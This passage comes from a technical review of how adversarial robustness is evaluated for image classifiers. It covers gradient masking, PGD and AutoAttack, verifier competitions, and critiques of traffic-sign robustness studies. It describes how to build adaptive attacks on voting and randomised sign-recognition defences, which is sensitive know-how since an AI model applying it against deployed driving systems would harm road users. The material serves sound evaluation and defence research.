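In the second row, the true class contributes nothing to the gradient. The attack can still raise the second score, but the gradient no longer indicates which pixels would lower the first. In the third row, every derivative is zero, so the input gradient is zero too. Because the sign of zero is zero, the step x + α · sign(0) leaves the image unchanged. With a random start, PGD stays at its starting point, and 20 restarts amount to 20 samples of random noise.

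Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 110 may raise its accuracy under PGD almost to its clean accuracy. The order of the scores stays the same for every image, so in exact arithmetic the network's decisions and true robust accuracy do not change.

### Checks on an attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. With remedies like those above, the three researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs that a defence masks its gradients, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) extended the advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The main checks follow from simple facts about the ball and the attacker:

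- Accuracy should never rise as ε rises, because a larger ball only adds perturbations.
- An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. It has the same budget and more information, and the attacker could always add the single-step result to the candidates.
- A very large budget should bring accuracy to zero. At an L∞ budget of 127.5/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, which gets only one label. At 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so no model that outputs more than one label has any true robust accuracy left.
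- Doubling the number of steps or restarts should change the result very little. If accuracy is still falling, the search hasn't finished.
- Perturbations computed on another network should not succeed where the white-box attack fails, and neither should random noise or an attack without gradients. A white-box attacker can try all of these as well.

If a model violates one of these rules, the attack is weak, but a weak attack can still pass some of the checks. With the scores in the third row of the table, adding steps changes nothing, so the fourth check finds no problem. The third check does, because accuracy stays high however large ε becomes. The checks therefore work best together, and the most useful single plot an evaluator can publish is probably a curve of accuracy against ε that continues until accuracy reaches zero.

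Pintor and colleagues automated part of this work. Their software monitors an attack while it runs, flags problems such as missing gradients, unstable predictions and a loss that is still rising at the last step, and suggests a fix for each. This helps because the final accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack made no progress.

### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the settings that evaluators most often get wrong. Their version of PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, chooses its own step size. It works as follows:

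1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole ball. Each move also carries over part of the previous one.
2. Pause at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint. Halve it as well if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the best loss hasn't improved since.
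4. After halving, continue from the best image so far.

The early steps explore the ball, and the later ones refine the best result. If an attack jumps back and forth over a peak, it triggers the first condition, and its steps shrink until it can converge.

Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss. Write z_y for the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ for the three highest scores in order. Their difference of logits ratio is

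DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where the maximum runs over the wrong classes. It is negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so all three rows of the softmax table give −0.5, and the gradient no longer vanishes because the model is confident.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two use APGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a targeted form of the new loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, all but one were less accurate under attack than their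 papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence, though. Against the classifier that rounds its pixels, the three gradient attacks would still compute a gradient of zero, so the result would depend entirely on Square Attack. An evaluator who knows about the rounding can do better by writing an attack for that model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences this way, although the defences' designers had already tried to write such attacks.

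### Proving that a ball is safe

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the margin, the true class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, is positive for every image in the ball. It can return a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

This can happen in a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The margin is 1.5 minus the sum of the two units.

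The verifier first computes that both units lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove the ball safe, because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which no input can cause. The verifier then splits the ball at x = 0. For positive x, the second unit is always 0, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. For negative x, the first unit is always 0 and the same bound holds, so the verifier has proved the whole ball safe. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the bound on the positive half would be −0.2, and x = 1 would be a counterexample.

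Each further split can double the number of cases. Twenty hidden units with uncertain signs allow about a million sign combinations, and image networks have thousands of units. The strongest tools compute tighter bounds than these simple ranges and process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

The share of test images proved safe is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the share on which an attack fails is an upper bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained to make proofs easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The upper bound includes both the images it proved safe and those on which it ran out of time.

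| L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Lower bound on robust accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |

At 8/255, the bounds determine each network's robust accuracy to within about 1.3 percentage points, which no attack could do alone. At 2/255, the ranges overlap so much that either network could be more robust.

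### How often plain PGD misses

The 2026 competition also allows a direct test of PGD's reliability. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples with PGD and then tries to prove the ball safe with bounds alone. Ladner and colleagues list how many cases each tool refuted by finding a counterexample. Four of the benchmarks test image classifiers in much the same way as the sign experiments do. The last two columns show the highest count that any single tool reached.

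| Benchmark | Cases | Refuted by SuperSimple | Most refuted | Most proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 39 | 139 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 180 | 126 | 127 | 25 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 11 | 11 | 27 |

PGD found no counterexample in 435 of these 640 cases. Other tools proved at least 318 of the 435 safe and found counterexamples for at least five, while up to 112 remained unresolved. In about 98% of the settled cases, therefore, PGD found no counterexample because none existed.

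This is good evidence for PGD on ordinary image networks, but it probably overstates somewhat how well the attack works. The unresolved cases are the hard ones, and some may contain counterexamples that every tool missed. Most verifiers also begin with a gradient attack of their own, so the tools aren't independent.

PGD does far worse on networks built to defeat it. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted counterexamples in small networks to test whether verifiers would wrongly declare the L∞ balls containing them safe. For each chosen input, they drew a random perturbation close to the edge of the ball, then trained the network to misclassify that planted point while correctly classifying every perturbation PGD had found in the previous 300 rounds of training. They set the target margin for the misclassification at only 0.01 because a larger one made the point easier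 for attacks to find.

The researchers planted 260 counterexamples in 26 networks and attacked each ball with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps for PGD. In 206 balls, neither attack found a counterexample. The PGD run alone took five million gradients per input, 2,500 times as many as the heaviest attack in Mądry and colleagues' tables. More steps and restarts would presumably have changed little, so adding them as a check would not have revealed that the attacks had failed.

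AutoAttack was not at full strength here. Its DLR loss needs at least three class scores and the networks have only two, so the part of AutoAttack that uses this loss can't have run in its standard form.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points lay from the nearest correctly classified input. For one network with 25 input values and ε = 0.5, the average L∞ distance was 0.00026. If the misclassified region were a cube reaching that far in each direction, a random point in the ball would land in it with probability about 10⁻⁸². The training had also removed any slope that might lead an attack to the region.

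Inputs in this benchmark run from −1 to 1, so 0.00026 corresponds to about 0.03 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Saving the image would usually move it out of such a region. Counterexamples like these disprove the claim that heavy PGD is always reliable, but they give little evidence of how often a normally trained sign classifier has adversarial examples that PGD misses.

Of the 60 cases in the 2026 version of the benchmark, Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple refuted none and α,β-CROWN refuted 45. Another tool that uses PGD, n2v, refuted 14, so the details of the search matter even on this benchmark.

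### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, had wrongly certified as safe some balls that contained planted counterexamples. Both used a library that treated pooling windows as always moving by their own width. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, wrongly declared 90% to 100% of the planted cases safe on three of the networks.

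*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also describes counterexamples so close to the decision boundary that, because of rounding, they fooled the network on one computer but not on another. All 50 SoundnessBench cases that year had a counterexample. Under the strict scoring, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with refuting all 50, but also credited NeuralSAT with proving 12 of them and a tool called CORA with proving 18. When the organisers allowed an error of one in a million in the outputs, they counted those 30 proofs as mistakes.

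For 2026, the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples and required every input to lie exactly within the ball. A tool still gets its points if its counterexample's outputs miss the decision boundary by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to overturn another tool's proof.

### The traffic-sign benchmark

In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) built one of the competition's benchmarks from three networks trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The networks are binarised, which means nearly all their weights, and many of the values passed between layers, are either 1 or −1. This makes them small enough for cheap hardware in a car.

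| Input size | Parameters | Clean accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 81.54% |

Each network is tested on three randomly chosen test images at five L∞ radii: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the 0–255 scale. That makes 45 cases across the three networks. A tool has 480 seconds for each case, or six hours in total. The pixel values may be fractions, so a counterexample at radius 1 could disappear when saved as an ordinary image.

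The table shows results for 2023, 2025 and 2026. "Rejected" means the organisers judged an answer wrong or found no valid counterexample with it.

| Year | Tool | Proved safe | Refuted | Rejected | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| 2023 | NeuralSAT | 0 | 31 | 4 | 10 |
| 2023 | Marabou | 0 | 18 | 1 | 26 |
| 2023 | PyRAT | 0 | 7 | 1 | 37 |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 43 | 0 | 2 |
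| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 0 | 23 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 44 |

No tool proved any case safe in any of these years. The main reason in 2025 was that 43 of the 45 cases had counterexamples, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so at most two could be proved safe. Nine cases have radius 1, so even if both open cases were among them, at least seven had a counterexample that changed each colour value by at most one brightness level.

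The 2026 result is less clear. The best tool left nine cases open. These could in principle be all nine at radius 1, and some may be among the 22 that Vibecheck refuted. The drop from 43 to 36 doesn't show that anything became more robust, because although the networks are the same, the images may differ, and both the tools and the rules for valid counterexamples changed.

Nine images a year are far too few to estimate a robust accuracy for GTSRB, and binarised networks may be unusually fragile. They are also hard to attack with PGD. A function that outputs only 1 or −1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which gives the attack no direction to follow, and programmers have to substitute a made-up derivative even to train such a network. Plain PGD with the true derivative could easily give a robust accuracy close to the clean 96% for the largest of these networks, even though the verifiers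 found counterexamples in most of the balls they searched. SuperSimple entered every benchmark in 2026, but it is missing from the traffic-sign results, which leave out tools that timed out on every case.

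## White-box results on the LISA, German and Arabic sign datasets

Published accuracies under PGD range from 4% to 92% for sign classifiers with ordinary training. The top of this range is higher than expected, because plain PGD should work well on the networks in most traffic-sign experiments, which aren't binarised or designed to defeat gradient attacks. Differences between the networks and between the signs explain part of the range, but the attacks' settings probably explain more.

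### American signs

Tadessa and colleagues attacked the small 47-class network they had trained on LISA. The network classifies 84.93% of clean test images correctly. Both attacks had full access to the weights, and PGD took ten steps of 0.02. They don't report whether PGD began at a random point, how many times it ran, or which pixel scale ε refers to. The last two columns convert ε to brightness levels on the two most likely scales.

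| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | ε if pixels run from 0 to 1 | ε if it applies to normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | – | 12.40% | 12.8/255 | 6.4/255 |
| 0.10 | 17.26% | 5.19% | 25.5/255 | 12.8/255 |
| 0.15 | – | 4.46% | 38.3/255 | 19.1/255 |
| 0.20 | 11.26% | 4.21% | 51/255 | 25.5/255 |
| 0.30 | 9.48% | 4.21% | 76.5/255 | 38.3/255 |
| 0.40 | 8.83% | – | 102/255 | 51/255 |
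| 0.50 | 7.86% | – | 127.5/255 | 63.8/255 |
| 0.60 | 7.29% | – | 153/255 | 76.5/255 |

PGD lowers accuracy more at 0.10 than FGSM does at 0.60, so the FGSM figures can't be the network's true robust accuracy. Judging by the PGD results, they overstate it by at least 12 percentage points at 0.10 and 3 points at 0.60, whichever pixel scale is right. The network's lowest accuracy under PGD is also far below the roughly 23% it would get by always answering "stop".

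PGD reduced accuracy to exactly 4.21% at perturbation limits of both 0.20 and 0.30. Tadessa and colleagues don't comment on this, but the likely reason is that ten steps of 0.02 can't change a pixel value by more than 0.20. An attack that starts from the clean image would therefore produce the same images at both limits. A random start would have given different starting points at the larger limit, so the identical results suggest that the attack didn't use one. If so, the result for 0.30 is a second measurement at 0.20.

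Accuracy had almost stopped falling by then. All the percentages in the paper are consistent with a test set of 1,234 images, so the drop in accuracy between 0.15 and 0.20 would be only three images.

The pixel scale matters more. The team normalised the images with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, which doubles the width of the pixel range. If the attack worked on the normalised values, the smallest PGD budget is about 6/255, and if it worked on the original ones, about 13/255. (Elsewhere Tadessa and colleagues describe the normalised images as having zero mean and unit variance. Taken literally, that would call for a third conversion, using a standard deviation that they don't give.)

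Tadessa and colleagues introduce their experiment as a study of imperceptible perturbations, which is at least arguable at 6/255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most altered birds at 4/255, but Zhao and colleagues' participants flagged only 27% of altered images at 8/255. The description is much harder to defend at 13/255, which is well above the usual limit of 8/255. All the other budgets in the table are about 13/255 or more on either scale, so only the drop to 12.40% could plausibly concern changes people tend to miss, and nobody tested these images on viewers. Tadessa and colleagues acknowledge that their larger perturbations become visible and can eventually mislead people about the sign.

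The network's accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 is also unclear. On the normalised scale, this budget is 0.063, which lies between two tested values, so the same attack would probably reduce accuracy to between 5% and 12%. On the other scale, it is 0.031, which is below every tested value, and accuracy could be between 12% and 85%.

The value of ε can be unclear even when a paper gives it in two forms. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) attacked an object detector instead of a sign classifier and equated an ε of 0.04 with 8/255, but 0.04 is about 10/255.

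Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, attacked a much larger network, Inception-V3, on 1,451 test images of 18 American sign types. They started from LISA, but many of the images must have come from elsewhere or from augmentation, because 171 of them show a 55 mph sign and LISA's original annotations include only two such signs.

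Inception-V3 was 98% accurate on clean images. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, its accuracy fell to 75% under FGSM and 8% under PGD. Khan and colleagues don't report the pixel scale or PGD's steps, so a comparison with the smaller network is rough, but at the same nominal ε the two networks' accuracies differ by 58 points under FGSM and only 3 points under PGD. In Pavlitska and colleagues' tests, general-purpose networks mostly resisted localised perturbations better than the standard sign networks. Inception-V3 has hardly any such advantage under PGD, although FGSM results alone would suggest a large one.

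### German and Arabic signs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) tested three general-purpose networks on half of the GTSRB test set (6,315 images) and part of ArTS, a collection of Arabic traffic signs in 24 classes. PGD took ten steps from a random start, with a step size of one fifth of ε. The paper doesn't report the pixel scale, but if values run from 0 to 1, the two values of ε are about 8/255 and 13/255.

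| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM, 0.03 | FGSM, 0.05 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.95% | 92.15% | 46.90% | 41.62% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 96.04% | 56.77% | 51.29% |
| GTSRB | EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 96.77% | 55.47% | 51.12% |
| ArTS | AlexNet | 98.55% | 97.39% | 95.45% | 82.11% | 77.86% |
| ArTS | VGG16 | 99.56% | 98.55% | 97.39% | 90.24% | 89.40% |
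| ArTS | EfficientNetB0 | 99.39% | 99.25% | 99.01% | 92.14% | 92.21% |

On German signs at a perturbation budget of 0.03, FGSM lowers each network's accuracy by about one percentage point and PGD lowers it by 41 to 47 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the networks withstand FGSM but are highly vulnerable to PGD. However, both attacks did surprisingly little damage compared with those on Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell to 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD at a budget of 8/255.

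The PGD results also level off as the budget grows. A budget of 0.03 lowers the German-sign networks' accuracy by more than 40 points, and raising it to 0.05 lowers accuracy by only another 4 to 5.5. On Arabic signs, EfficientNetB0's measured accuracy is even slightly higher at the larger budget, although its true robust accuracy can't increase with the budget. The difference is about four images, based on the roughly 5,430 Arabic test images implied by the paper's safety scores, and could come from the random start. It is stranger that increasing the budget by two thirds did no extra damage.

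Accuracy does not capture the full effect of the larger budget. Gao and colleagues graded every possible mistake by its danger, from harmless (reading a pedestrian crossing as a school crossing) to severe (reading a speed limit of 30 as 80). EfficientNetB0 made 16 severe errors on the clean German images, 118 under PGD at 0.03 and 169 at 0.05.

### Attacks on a vote

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether the three networks do better when they vote. A soft vote adds up the networks' probabilities for each class, with or without weights, and picks the class with the highest total. In a hard vote, each network votes for one class. The weights are inversely proportional to a risk score that counts a severe error ten times as heavily as a minor one. In the first experiment, the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0.

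| Voting method, on GTSRB | Clean | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97.89% | 61.74% | 61.69% |
| Weighted hard vote | 98.16% | 60.74% | 60.86% |
| Unweighted soft vote | 98.34% | 61.85% | 61.87% |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 62.20% | 62.17% |

Gao and colleagues describe the vote as much more robust than a single model, but they compare these figures with the 46.90% of AlexNet, the weakest member. The weighted soft vote beats VGG16, the best single network under this attack, by about 5 points at 0.03. It makes 48 severe errors, against 118 for EfficientNetB0.

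Even these gains depend on which pictures the vote was tested on. Gao and colleagues describe no attack on the vote itself, and they don't say which network's gradients produced the pictures. A weighted hard vote always returns the answer of a network that holds more than half of the weight. They don't list the weights for the adversarial tests, but on clean images the weighted hard vote matches EfficientNetB0 exactly in accuracy, safety score and both error counts on both datasets, so it almost certainly just repeats EfficientNetB0's answers.

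EfficientNetB0 and the weighted vote should then also have the same accuracy under attack, but at 0.03 on German signs, EfficientNetB0 keeps 55.47% in its own PGD test and the vote keeps 60.74%. A random start can't fully explain the gap, because FGSM has none and its results also differ, at 97.32% and 97.82%. The vote must have been tested on different images, probably ones computed on another network.

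An attacker who fools EfficientNetB0 also fools the weighted hard vote, so the vote can't be more robust than EfficientNetB0. The vote's reported accuracy is therefore too high by at least 5 points at 0.03 and nearly 10 points at 0.05.

A soft vote needs a direct attack, which is easy to write. With gᵢ for network i's probability of the true class and wᵢ for its weight, the attacker maximises

J = −log Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ(x + δ)

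Each step computes one gradient from each of the three networks, so the attack takes about three times as much computation as an attack on one network. Without such a test, the 62% measures how the system handles pictures that may have been meant for something else.

### Why PGD's damage levels off

Gao and colleagues don't discuss the flat PGD results, so the explanations here are inferences. Short steps aren't the cause, because ten steps of ε/5 cover a distance of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range.

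Real robustness could produce a flat curve if some signs, perhaps those in blurred or dark pictures, are easy to attack and the rest are very hard. But about half of the German images would then have to withstand every change of up to 0.05, which would be remarkable if 0.05 means 13/255, since Gao and colleagues describe no adversarial training for these networks.

Vanishing gradients fit the flat curve better. The network would misclassify images with a usable gradient at the small budget, and would still classify correctly at both budgets the images on which it is too confident. This would explain why PGD failed on some images, but not why FGSM failed on nearly all the images where PGD succeeded, since those must have had usable gradients somewhere nearby.

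If ε applies to normalised input values, the real perturbation budget may be much smaller than it looks. That would help explain why FGSM had so little effect, but not why PGD was so effective at the same ε.

The other possibility is a clipping error. If the PGD code clipped normalised inputs to the range from 0 to 1, it would erase the darker tones regardless of the perturbation budget. The FGSM images would keep those tones if the FGSM code didn't clip.

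The voting results suggest that the effect of PGD was more like damage to the pictures than an adversarial perturbation, because it was about equally strong whatever the budget and whichever network's gradients the attack used. The pictures in the voting test probably weren't computed from EfficientNetB0's gradients, yet the PGD versions lowered that network's accuracy by about 37 points, while the FGSM versions lowered it by a third of a point. The PGD figure barely changed when ε rose from 0.03 to 0.05. On Arabic signs at ε = 0.03, EfficientNetB0 was slightly less accurate on the voting test's PGD pictures (91.69%) than on PGD pictures computed from its own gradients (92.14%).

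The cause of these results remains uncertain. The attacks were far less effective on the Arabic signs than on the German ones, and a clipping error would explain this difference only if the Arabic images were brighter or easier to recognize without their dark tones. Several causes may also have acted together.

Plotting accuracy under the same PGD code at budgets from 0 to 0.5 would help distinguish between the explanations. The plot needs one curve for cross-entropy and one for AutoAttack's DLR loss. The evaluator should also record the largest pixel change in brightness levels to check the budget the attack actually used.

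| Explanation | Accuracy at ε = 0 | Cross-entropy, as ε grows | DLR loss, as ε grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clipping | Far below clean accuracy | Starts low, changes slowly | Starts equally low |
| Vanishing gradients | Equal to clean accuracy | Levels off at a high value | Falls much further |
| Budget smaller than stated | Equal to clean accuracy | Falls late | Falls equally late, with small recorded pixel changes |
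| Real robustness | Equal to clean accuracy | Falls late | Falls equally late, with pixel changes as large as stated |

Tadessa and colleagues list 84.93% accuracy at ε = 0 for both of their attacks. If they ran the attacks at that setting, which takes a minute, the result would rule out a clipping error in their code. But they may have copied in the clean accuracy instead.

### The hybrid defence

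Khan and colleagues built a system around the Inception-V3 network that PGD had reduced to 8%. It classifies a sign in three stages:

1. Inception-V3 proposes a label, and a text reader looks for words or numbers on the sign. If the text matches a known sign, the system trusts the text.
2. If it finds no match, the system cuts eight random crops for Inception-V3 and ten for a second network, ResNet-152, and enlarges each crop to full size.
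3. The 18 resulting labels go to a vote, and the most common one wins.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception-V3) | 98% | 75% | 8% |
| JPEG compression | 88% | 76% | 24% |
| Colours cut to 4 bits | 98% | 75% | 11% |
| Black-and-white conversion | 98% | 66% | 57% |
| Random crops alone | 99% | 84% | 58% |
| Hybrid | 99% | 89% | 87% |

Khan and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but their tests of the hybrid are grey-box by their own definition. They define a white-box attacker as one who knows both the model and the defence, and a grey-box attacker as one who knows only the model. They computed every attack on plain Inception-V3, without the crops, the text reader or ResNet-152.

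The attack did not use the gradients of ResNet-152, which has ten of the 18 votes. If ResNet-152 labels all its crops correctly, Inception-V3's votes make no difference. The 87% may therefore mostly reflect how poorly perturbations made for Inception-V3 work on ResNet-152 and on the text reader. Khan and colleagues give no result for ResNet-152 alone on the attacked pictures, so it is unclear how much the other parts contribute.

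The hybrid's accuracy also hardly fell when ε rose from 0.05 to 0.2, while Inception-V3's dropped to nearly zero. The paper presents this as evidence of resilience to strong attacks. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.2 lets the attack shift each pixel by 51 of 255 brightness levels, which is enough to erase any digits within 102 levels of their background. Accuracy that stays high at such budgets is a reason to suspect that the attack was not working properly.

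A proper test would attack every part of the hybrid at once. The attacker would average the gradient over many random crops, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did against other randomised defences, and maximise the combined loss of both classifiers. For signs with text, the attack would include the text reader, which also consists of neural networks. The hybrid may well remain more robust than Inception-V3 alone, since one perturbation would have to fool several components within the same norm limit, but how much more robust is unknown.

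An attacker without access to a model may have to compute perturbations on another one. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021) computed PGD images for GTSRB on a two-layer network with 94% accuracy and tested them on a second network with 96% accuracy. The attack worked well at small ε, and its success rate fell as ε grew.

If ε were a norm budget, that would clearly indicate a failing attack, but here ε is the size of each step, and large steps can overshoot. Kumar and colleagues describe no projection, so the total change could be many times ε. But their formula adds every step to the original image, so code that followed it literally would repeat the same FGSM step. That might be why extra iterations hardly helped. They show success rates only in plots, and the results don't correspond to any known norm limit.

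### Adversarially trained sign classifiers

*Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017) combined training on adversarial examples with defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's probabilities. It reports better resistance to FGSM and to an attack that changes a few influential pixels. The adversarial test images were generated using a different network, so the results don't show how well the defended network would resist attacks that use its own gradients.

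Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, trained a ResNet-18 on GTSRB with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and taught it rules about signs at the same time. Extra outputs predict a sign's shape, colour and symbol, and a penalty applies when these don't support the predicted class. With equal weights, the penalty is

L = −log min(1, p₁p₂p₃ / p_class)

Suppose the network assigns "stop" a probability of 0.9, but assigns the octagonal shape 0.9, the red colour 0.8 and the stop symbol 0.5. The product of the three attribute probabilities is 0.36, its ratio to the "stop" probability is 0.4, and the penalty is about 0.92. If all three attributes had a probability of 1, the penalty would be zero.

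Sarvestani and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by only about 10 points over clean training. Adding the rules raised it by another 18.1 points when they trained with FGSM and 17.35 when they trained with PGD. The 10-point gain is small compared with the 42 points that Mądry and colleagues got on CIFAR-10. Either the adversarial training was weak, perhaps because it was short, or the undefended network kept unusually high accuracy under the attack. Either explanation would affect how much of the later gain comes from the rules.

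A second penalty encourages the network to spread its probability over signs with the same attributes, such as all the speed limits. That may make its mistakes easier to interpret, but confusing two speed limits is often a severe error on Gao and colleagues' scale.

The best version of the model in *RPF-MAD* (2025) kept 78.20% accuracy on German signs under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the highest in this group of studies. The test used 1,000 images, so sampling error alone is about 2.6 points either way. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture, then fine-tuned all its layers on GTSRB using ten-step PGD examples. The paper's success rates for some milder attacks imply a clean accuracy of about 90%.

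That result depends heavily on the training. In another set of comparisons in the same paper, accuracies were about 58% to 65% under 20-step PGD and 44% to 50% under AutoAttack. One network kept 64.52% under PGD and 49.33% under AutoAttack, so nearly a quarter of the accuracy remaining under PGD was not real robustness, although PGD had enough steps to cross the ball several times.

The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack also appears outside road signs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same budget, but the difference was less than 2 points on Mądry and colleagues' public model. A PGD-only result for a newly trained sign network could therefore be nearly right or about 15 points too high.

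Gao and colleagues' results also look odd beside these figures. Their EfficientNetB0, with no adversarial training, kept 55.47% under PGD at a nominal budget close to 8/255, not far below some of the adversarially trained networks. A weak attack or a smaller actual budget seems a more likely explanation than robustness the network was not trained for.

Networks need separate training to resist attacks that make large changes to a few pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results for networks trained on 32 × 32 German signs against attacks that could change up to 72 pixels (the L0 budget), then tested with a budget of 12, about 1% of the image. They were 97.8% to 98.6% accurate on clean images and 63.2% to 67.8% accurate under the group of sparse attacks introduced in *Sparse-PGD*. These results can't be ranked against the 78.20%,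 because the two sets of permitted changes barely overlap.

Some newer defences address other threats. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) certifies 53.5% to 60.0% of 2,000 German test images against any square patch covering about 2.4% of the picture, whatever its content and position. Because this guarantee is proven, a better search for a patch of this size can't lower the figures, but the guarantee doesn't cover faint changes to the whole image. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports gains on GTSRB and LISA against shadows, stickers and light, and leaves adaptive gradient attacks to future work.

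### Settings and results side by side

The table lists the attacks and their settings. Robust accuracy for the two combined systems was measured on adversarial images that weren't computed against the whole system.

| Study and model | Norm | ε | Pixel scale | Steps | Restarts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadessa and colleagues, small network, LISA | L∞ | 0.05 | Not reported | 10 of 0.02 | Not reported | 84.93% | 12.40% |
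| Tadessa and colleagues, same network | L∞ | 0.10 | Not reported | 10 of 0.02 | Not reported | 84.93% | 5.19% |
| Khan and colleagues, Inception-V3, 18 U.S. sign types | L∞ | 0.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 98% | 8% |
| Khan and colleagues, hybrid | L∞ | 0.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 99% | 87% |
| Gao and colleagues, EfficientNetB0, GTSRB | L∞ | 0.03 | Not reported | 10 of 0.006 | Random start, number not reported | 98.16% | 55.47% |
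| Gao and colleagues, weighted soft vote, GTSRB | L∞ | 0.03 | Not reported | 10 of 0.006 | Random start, number not reported | 98.35% | 62.20% |
| Gao and colleagues, EfficientNetB0, ArTS | L∞ | 0.05 | Not reported | 10 of 0.01 | Random start, number not reported | 99.39% | 92.21% |
| Kumar and colleagues, transfer to a second network, GTSRB | Not reported | Not reported (their ε is a step size) | Not reported | Until the loss levels off | Not reported | 96% | Success rates in plots only |
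| *RPF-MAD*, best ResNet-18, GTSRB | L∞ | 8/255 | 0 to 1 | Set by AutoAttack | Set by AutoAttack | About 90% (inferred) | 78.20% |
| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, GTSRB | L0 | 12 pixels | Not needed | Set by the sparse attacks | Set by the sparse attacks | 97.8–98.6% | 63.2–67.8% |

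## From altered image files to signs on the road

PGD adds its perturbation to a finished image file. Someone who alters a road sign makes the change before the camera takes the picture, so printing, distance, angle, light and the camera's processing can distort it before it reaches the classifier.

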